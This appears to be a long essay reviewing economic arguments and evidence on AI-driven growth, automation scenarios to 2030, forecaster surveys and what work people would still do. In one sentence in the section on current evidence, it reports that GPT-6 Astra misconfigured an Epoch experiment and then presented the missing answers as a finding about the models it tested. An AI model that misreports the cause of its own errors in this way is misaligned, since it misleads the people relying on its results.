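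To estimate how much technological progress research effort produces, they use a model like Jones's, which allows for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find. They calculate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, total research effort must rise about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. This is roughly because effort that doubles every year adds up to about 1,020 times the first year's effort after ten years, which is close to the total of about 1,240 times after a century if effort grows by 4% a year. In the conservative case, their model gives more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

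### Thinking is not enough

This last step is the weakest because technology in the model depends only on thought. Researchers also need laboratories, materials and time. Smarter researchers could not speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and raise the required increase in thinking tenfold, to about 10,000-fold. Whether that is enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, a 600-fold rise in overall research effort requires 360,000 times as much thinking, which is far more than 10,000-fold but well within the conservative case's ten-million-fold rise. If the elasticity is 0.5, more thinking alone can at most double overall research effort, and a 600-fold rise would require at least 300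 times as many experiments.

One of their three replies is that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is plausible to a point, since AI has already moved quickly in mathematics. But many of the past century's discoveries can't substitute for one another. The theory of computation might have come from thought alone, while penicillin, jet aircraft and the contraceptive pill all needed a lot of trial and error. A century of progress in theory would be remarkable, but it wouldn't improve health or raise incomes as much as the last century did.

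They also expect AI to design much better experiments by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on planning them and analysing the results. TasteVal partly supports this, since the best model needed less than half as much experimental computing as a human expert. But that saving would have to be far larger to substitute for a 300-fold increase in experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that society would build more laboratories and eventually have robots run them. This is the best of their three replies, but it changes the argument, because rapid progress in the experimental sciences would then have to wait for rapid industrial growth, which they expect to follow that progress.

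### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid industrial growth driven by AI and robots. Today, a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all skilled work, they could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the power stations and factories those robots need. Industry could then keep doubling without waiting for more workers. Based on how quickly people now build factories and robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could double every few years, or even every few months. They note that some living things copy themselves in days, so machines might eventually double even faster.

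The start would be slower because people would have to build the first good robots, perhaps with AI directing their work. In March 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Mass production should then cut the price. They give the example of solar panels, which have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

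Even a small amount of remaining human work would limit growth. If people still had to do a twentieth of the work of making each robot, a given workforce could make at most 20 times as many robots as it could without automation, so yearly production would stop growing after a little over four doublings. Twenty times today's industrial output would still transform the world, but it is far less than would be possible if labour set no limit.

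Energy use could double several times before it neared a physical limit. People use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much as we use now. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under seven years and equal half of all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about twelve. If fusion reactors supplied that much, their waste heat alone would warm the Earth by tens of degrees.

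Environmental damage could become intolerable long before that. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment even if AI made production much cleaner, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. A rich economy could in principle grow mainly through software and services, but the industrial explosion consists of mines, factories and power stations, so the objection applies fully to it.

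### Doubling the workforce

The economic version of the argument needs no new inventions at all. Cunningham puts his 100 million AGIs, which can do every job a person can, into the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, with labour earning two-thirds of income:

output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If the effective workforce doubles and capital stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. This is a rise of about 59%, whereas Cunningham's draft gives a third. Building more offices or machines would raise output further.

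Capital then starts to catch up. Suppose the capital stock starts at three times yearly output, 5% of it wears out each year, and people invest 25% of what they produce. If the effective workforce keeps doubling every year, output grows by about 60% in the first year and 75% in the fifth, when the economy reaches 13 times its original size. Growth approaches 100% a year as the shortage of capital eases. Cunningham expects this to happen "pretty soon". On these assumptions it takes well over five years, but that hardly weakens his point.

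More researchers would also speed up technological progress. In Jones's model, long-run productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If that number doubled every year instead of rising by 5%, productivity would eventually grow 20 times as fast. Cunningham's conclusion is therefore hard to reject if one accepts his definition of AGI. It applies much less to AI that can do most jobs but not all.

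### When the slowest task sets the pace

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what happens if machines take over tasks one after another. In Cunningham's summary, growth can stay ordinary under steady automation as long as the tasks strongly complement each other, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Automating research could still make growth explosive.

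Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a common choice, and machines can do some share of the economy's work in unlimited amounts at no cost. The middle column of the table shows total output, relative to its starting level, if people keep doing the remaining tasks as before. The last column shows total output if displaced workers move into those remaining tasks.

| Share of work that machines do without limit | Output if other work is unchanged | Output if displaced workers take up other work |
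|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only a few per cent richer. Enormous gains come only when the last few tasks are automated. At 50% automation, how quickly people can change jobs makes the difference between doubling output and quadrupling it.

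Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks people still do "weak links" and concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones points out that each of us now has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. Jones still considers a large acceleration distinctly possible. He also warns that weak links may cause the dangers to arrive before the economic gains, because an AI that was superhuman only at software could add little to output and still wreck the financial system.

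The same model can produce very different forecasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that in the United States, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation has helped mainly by moving tasks to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) puts automation's share of past growth at about half. One of Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, cited in Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, has output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this is too slow and predicts at least 30%, because its writer expects automation to come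 sooner.

Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect growth to start slowly. How long it stays slow depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a model of the American economy up to 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and some of its authors work for the company. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

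The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and AI can affect only these jobs. The other group includes everyone else, from electricians to care assistants. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some of the people who did them have to look for work in the other group, which takes time and leaves some of them unemployed. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the table above.

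Each scenario depends mainly on how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks appear for people. The scenarios start in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks at that point and that people used it for those tasks 10% of the time, so it did about 1.4% of all work. The 14% figure comes from how people in each occupation use Anthropic's models. The 10% figure is a judgement based on a government survey in which 18% of firms used AI. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

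| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
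| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

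In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it on 40% of those, and the gain each time is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these gives a direct productivity gain of 0.032, or about 3%. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from investment. AI makes computers and other equipment more profitable, so the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would otherwise have been.

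In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth of 15% a year would double total income every five years if it lasted, yet workers as a group would earn almost the same as they would without AI. They would receive 45% of an economy about a third larger, instead of 60% of the smaller economy without AI. Owners of capital would receive the whole gain, raising their income by 81%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would replace cognitive workers' lost income.

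Some of these results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure well. If investors are slower to provide capital, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage falls 9% below its path without AI. If they provide as much as firms want at the usual return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%. The finding that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed assumes that their wages close only half the gap to the market level each year. If their wages are fully flexible, 2.6% are unemployed, but their pay is 42% lower than it would have been without AI. If their wages are very rigid, 24% are unemployed and the rest earn slightly more than without AI.

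Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the small effects of AI so far fit all of them, and Korinek and colleagues say none can yet be ruled out. But the extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise about 20-fold in three and a half years. That would have been extraordinary for any earlier technology, and firms would have to change much faster than the evidence on adoption suggests.

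Even the extreme scenario is much less dramatic than the world MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also gives AI only a small role in discovery. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy does more research, but by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public introduction to the scenarios, describes recursive self-improvement as the likely cause of the extreme one. But the model represents self-improvement only as a larger assumed productivity gain, and research in it never makes AI better. The model is a useful guide to what automating office work might do within a few years, but it can't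 test whether a century of progress might happen in a decade.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. While 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% thought it never would. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. About 30% thought AI would save no time on tasks that suited it, and 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

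When the researchers fed each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, which is very close to the substantial scenario. This supports that scenario less than it seems to, because only 3,259 people answered every question the calculation needed, and the researchers took the remaining settings, such as how quickly investors supply capital, from the substantial scenario itself.

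The answers to Morning Consult imply GDP growth of about 3.6% a year for 2025–2029, but respondents did not predict that figure themselves. When another survey asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, their median was 2.4% a year over the same period. People seem to expect very capable AI without expecting the growth that economists' models would derive from it.

### Why economists expect so little

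The Forecasting Research Institute ran that other survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent about eight hours on it on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, so the few who took part may be unusual, although weighting the economists to resemble those invited made little difference to the results.

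The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table shows the median growth forecasts.

| | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
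| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth over 2025–2029 would average about 3.6% a year in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and 7.6% in their extreme one. The economists expected less growth from AI that beats people at most things, including physical work, than the model produces when AI does an eighth of all work and robots don't improve. Rapid progress might arrive only at the end of that period, which makes the first forecast less strange. The forecast for the late 2040s is much harder to explain, because by then society would have had 20 years to use such machines.

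One explanation is that the bottlenecks are real. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, and the researchers had reminded them that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and climate change. But most of these other problems would exist with or without rapid AI, so they can explain low growth in general but not why rapid AI would add so little to it.

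Weak links can't explain the small difference by themselves either. The extra 1.5% a year that Cunningham finds hard to understand would make the economy about 45% larger by 2050 than slow progress would. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines could produce that gain by taking over less than a third of all work, even if none of the displaced workers found other work. In the scenario, machines surpass people at most work. So either adoption would have to be very slow, or the remaining tasks would have to be much harder to work around than economists usually assume.

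The other explanation is that many respondents didn't take the premise literally. Cunningham admits that he didn't take AGI literally himself until recently, despite working on the economics of AI for two years, though he doesn't accuse the respondents of the same. Some people defend the moderate forecasts by arguing that AGI might either raise GDP or wreck the economy, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. Cunningham replies that forecasters who believed this would have lowered their pessimistic estimates for the rapid scenario, but they appear to have raised them. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, the tenth percentile was 1.2% growth with rapid progress and 0.7% without that assumption.

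The job forecasts also suggest that respondents didn't take the premise literally. The economists expected white-collar work to remain at about a fifth of the labour force in 2050 even in the rapid scenario, although AI would by then have outperformed every paralegal and clerical worker for 20 years at no greater cost. Assuming rapid progress also made no clear difference to which occupations they expected to grow by 2030, though few people ranked each occupation. Many respondents seem to have imagined a better version of today's AI, though some may have thought that laws or customers would insist on human workers.

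O'Neill and colleagues compared published studies and found that high and low growth estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Karger and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their survey, that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. Both findings could be right, since the published studies assumed different kinds of AI, while the survey gave everyone the same description. But according to a passage quoted by Bayesian Investor, two people who chose the survey's rapid scenario may still have had quite different abilities in mind. Some of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about AI.

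The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Adoption lags and shortages of chips and power are good reasons to expect modest growth up to 2030, whatever AI can do by then. For 2050, it is difficult to arrive at a forecast of 3.5% without assuming that people still do most of the work, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario the economists were asked to consider.

AI companies are spending as if they expect much more. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a study that tries to infer their expectations from investment by the five largest cloud companies. The study projects that this investment will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. In its model, spending on that scale makes sense if average economic growth rises from 2% to 7% a year. The model has no delays or other frictions, and the companies could be wrong. A company may also build data centres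 because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it doubts that the economy will grow faster.

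## What would people still do?

The economists' forecasts for 2050 seem to assume that people will still do most of the work. If machines could do nearly all of it, people might still have jobs, some of them well paid. Employers would usually hire a person because computing was too scarce to spend on the job, because a law or an insurer required a person, or because customers preferred one, and seldom because the person was better at the work. These reasons are less secure than the reason employers hire people today, when most things can't be made without them.

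### Four roles and what each depends on

After an intelligence explosion, AI systems would do the research and run the companies, so people would live mainly on what they own. That would work only if governments still protected people's property and people owned something that gains from AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, hosting a debate between the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, pointed out that most of an ordinary American's wealth is a house, which does little to help anyone build or run AI. Someone with no shares and no job would depend on whatever others chose to give them.

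In the distributed account, people work in teams with AI agents and keep their roles as long as they improve the team's results. That may not be long. In the mid-2000s, a chess player working with a program could beat a program playing alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from a human partner.

A person can even make the team worse. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The whole job then fails about 1% of the time. If a person who is right 98% of the time takes over one step, the job fails 2.9% of the time. Patel and Trammell expect this to become a reason to leave people out, especially once AI systems think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read.

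In the utility account, people are customers who decide what the machines are for. This role depends least on ability, but it isn't a job, so customers need money from somewhere else. They also need a supplier willing to do what they ask. Deciding is paid work only when someone does it for others, as founders and managers do. Cheap AI would let one person run a project that now takes a whole company, though nobody knows how many worthwhile projects cheaper labour would make possible.

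Where institutions adopt AI slowly, people become supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. These jobs last as long as laws, insurers or customers require a responsible person, and that person can tell good work from bad. In the debate, Imas noted that clients pay a lawyer partly so that somebody is accountable for the advice, and that licensing keeps people in some jobs whether or not customers care that a person does them. Trammell considers these protections transitional, because societies have often changed their minds about which tasks they trust only people to do. He may be right over a century, but a licensing law that lasted another thirty years would protect a worker for most of a career.

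### What an employer would pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if machines, given enough computing power, could do all economically valuable work, including physical and social work. This definition of AGI is as strict as Cunningham's. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or its price climbs without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics might belong here.

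In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even though the theory of trade suggests that people could specialise in whatever machines do least well. If only people made deliveries, machines would make more goods every year while the number of deliveries stayed the same, and the goods would pile up in warehouses. Eventually it would be worth using some of the computing power for deliveries. People might still drive vans alongside the machines, but economic growth would no longer depend on them.

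From then on, hiring a worker is equivalent to adding computing power. If replacing a van driver takes computing that could produce $50,000 worth of something else each year, the driver is worth $50,000 a year to an employer. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing always has other uses. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, since otherwise employers would automate the work.

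Labour's share of income can then be no larger than

human computing / (machine computing + human computing)

where "human computing" is the computing it would take to replace everyone. The bottom of the fraction keeps growing and the top doesn't, so the share goes to zero.

Wages don't have to fall with it. Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of computing could replace each of them, and each unit produces $50,000 a year. In the first four columns, technology stays the same and only the amount of computing grows. In the last column, better technology also doubles the output of each unit and each worker from one row to the next.

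| Units of computing | Output a year | Wage | Labour share | Wage with improving technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% | $200,000 |
| 99,900 | $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% | $400,000 |

Workers lose nothing in either case. Their share of income shrinks because machines produce almost all the new output, and the machines' owners receive the income from it. The last column corresponds to a second version of Restrepo's model, in which AI also does science. In that version, wages rise with technology, but the labour share still vanishes.

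A worker's pay depends on how much computing the work takes compared with other work. If better software cut the computing needed for every job to a third, each unit of computing would produce three times as much and wages would stay the same. If it did so only for translation, translators' pay would fall to about a third of its current level.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to and earn their old wages, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument fails if the zone needs something that AI production also uses. Farmers who stopped using AI would still need land, and the owner of a data centre might outbid them for it. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to make land and energy more plentiful, and that wages and income from land together would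 still be no lower than before. But farmers who rent could still end up poorer, because the income from the land goes to its owner.

The labour share might also take some time to vanish. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all our computers together could manage about 10^21, or as much as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Even a thousandfold increase would match at most 100 million brains. But the figure for computers comes from 2023, and machines already need far less computing than a brain does for some jobs, so this comparison probably overstates how safe people are.

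How workers experience the transition depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, employers automate each task only once it becomes worthwhile, and people move gradually to tasks that take more computing to automate. If software is the obstacle, a breakthrough can replace a whole group of workers at once. Those whose work can't yet be automated earn a large wage premium until the software arrives. AI is already much cheaper than people at many of the office tasks it does reliably, so office workers seem more likely to face sudden replacement than a gradual shift.

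### How long would AI need people to check it?

In Restrepo's model, workers compete with machines at the same tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to move to checking the machines' work instead. More computing keeps making work cheaper to produce, but a person still needs time to read a report or learn whether a decision turned out well. Checking therefore becomes scarce and limits how much useful work the economy gets from AI. They think this explains why AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

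They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The paper describes the runaway risk zone as the most worrying. A firm that lets agents manage a ten-year investment plan without checking them saves money now, but other people may bear much of the loss if the plan is bad. Competition pushes firms to deploy the agents anyway.

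Catalini and colleagues recommend that firms use a "sandwich", in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility. They say pay would shift towards people who can certify results or insure them, but they don't think the human layers are stable. Auditors learn to spot a suspicious account by doing years of simple audits, so if AI does the simple audits, fewer experts will be able to check the hard ones. Experts who correct an AI's mistakes also produce the data used to train AI to replace them.

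In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects jobs monitoring AI to be transitional. One possible reason is that checking AI's work saves less money as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of contracts, each mistake costs $10,000, and a lawyer who charges $60 to read a contract catches half of them. Reading a contract then saves $100 on average, which is more than the lawyer's fee. If the error rate falls to 1%, reading saves only $50, so the firm stops paying for it. Checking could still be worth paying for on larger contracts, where each mistake would cost more, but only if the lawyer could still spot the mistakes, which gets harder as AI improves.

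AI could check AI instead. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence because AIs share blind spots, which is also a problem for institutional alignment. That is a good reason to keep some people involved, since they make different mistakes, but it isn't a reason to expect people to remain the main checkers.

Finding errors is therefore probably the least durable part of the job, except where results take years to appear or nobody can define success. Deciding whether the result is what people wanted should last much longer, because the client has the final say even if an AI can predict the client's wishes. Somebody also has to be responsible for any damage. The law could require this to be a person indefinitely, but an insured company could pay the compensation just as well, and neither arrangement would employ many people.

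### Would people pay for people?

Imas thinks the lasting jobs will be in what he calls the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. His first example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop.

His broader argument comes from economic history. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites Diego Comin and colleagues, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they get richer. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spends 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

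Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%. People seem to see an AI-made object as reproducible even when it is unique. But the experiment measured the appeal of owning something exclusive, so it isn't much of a guide to whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse.

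Trammell takes the idea seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows how even a mild preference for people could keep the labour share high. He supposes that a consumer's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people. But if L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the share of spending that goes to people rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, so their total value falls.

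Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of the economy is still almost zero. Coca-Cola's original drink similarly fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as other companies brought out new drinks. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new things to sell.

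Time is another obstacle, because people can enjoy only one thing at a time. If an evening of machine-made entertainment were far better than a concert, many people wouldn't go to the concert even if it were free. Some very rich people also seem to want more capital no matter how much they own. They may compete for status by building rocket companies instead of hiring servants, and because they save so much, they could end up with most of the wealth.

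In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects to using the habits of today's billionaires as a guide to future spending. A rich person in medieval England spent more on human service than a poor one, but nobody could have predicted from that how people with the same income would spend it today. Imas replies that performers are the wrong example, since care, teaching and hospitality are relational too, and such work employs nearly 50 million Americans. But people do these jobs now mainly because machines can't. Who is right depends on how much of a nurse's pay, for example, is for being human, and Imas says nobody has collected the data. He suggests asking people how much more they would pay for a service if a person still did one part of it, for instance if a doctor delivered the diagnosis.

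Restrepo agrees with Trammell here. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

Trammell has the better argument about the labour share, because Imas's evidence mostly comes from periods when people were still needed to make things. But jobs wouldn't necessarily disappear even if labour's share did. In the table above, all 100 workers still have jobs when their share is 0.1%. Imas claims only that human services would remain a substantial part of the economy, and Trammell thinks wages might well rise even as labour's share vanished.

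Patel pointed out, though, that baristas and dancers would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, while machines would buy nothing from them. Money would drain out of the human economy unless the machines' owners spent it there. Imas also limits his argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that rely on exporting standard goods could lose their customers before they became rich enough to support such jobs at home.

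### What the evidence shows so far

The most direct test of paid work is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

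An AI system that fails most projects can still take a lot of work from freelancers. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, and it costs $25 to let an AI try first and to check the result. A client who hires the freelancer only when the AI fails pays about $319 per project on average and hires freelancers 41% less often. But freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over, because they come with a written brief and end with a finished product. Most employees also have to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues.

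Epoch AI has tried to test this kind of work by giving models tasks from its own office. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models.

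Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces. But it had already dropped an easier task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow the same pattern, with little economic effect until a model is good enough and then a sudden handover.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to how much of a job a model can take over, though Epoch's staff do only one kind of office work.

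Even a perfect score on such tests would leave much of people's work untested. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest models almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks.

Effects on employment are small but now visible. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices,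 usually for less pay. Yet the industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

Telephone operators had a similar experience. Imas said in the debate that American companies took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate their work, and that most operators found other jobs but at lower pay. He also said that as of June 2026, economists at Yale could find hardly any effect of AI on overall American employment. The clearest hint was that hiring of junior programmers had fallen slightly below its trend.

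We can't infer much from this about a world after AGI. People today can move to tasks that AI can't do, so every account predicts healthy employment for now, including Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. The most informative cases will be services that a machine already performs as well and as cheaply as a person, because customers then have a real choice. Driverless taxis are an early example, and Forethought's essay notes that many passengers prefer them to a car with a human driver. That is a bad sign for the relational sector, though a limited one, because few people take taxis for the driver's company.

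### Purpose and status without paid work

Restrepo ends his paper with a problem that income can't solve. People now have some reason to feel that their work matters, because the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. After AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed," so people would lose that reason.

Losing a job harms people's mental health. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those in work. Studies that followed people over time found that their mental health got worse when they lost a job and improved when they got a new one.

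Lack of work is only part of the reason unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They became noticeably more satisfied, though they still had no job and their days had hardly changed. People who retired from a job showed no such change. The most likely explanation is that society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. If AI put nearly everyone out of work, much of the shame of unemployment might disappear.

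People might struggle without jobs even if unemployment were normal and they received a regular income. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed and about three-quarters of families had nobody in work. Unemployment was normal there, yet people lost track of time and gave up activities that cost nothing. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. The villagers were also very poor and still hoped for work, so a prosperous society that had stopped expecting jobs might do better. But Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, a reason to meet others and a shared purpose, which a monthly payment doesn't provide.

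Other activities can provide them. Chess is more popular than ever and its top players are still famous, although no human has had a chance against the best programs for about twenty years. A children's coach or someone who looks after an elderly parent is also hard to replace, because the people they help want that particular person. Restrepo's model doesn't measure this. Status is harder to provide for everyone because it depends on rank, and although a society could have more kinds of contest, each would still have losers.

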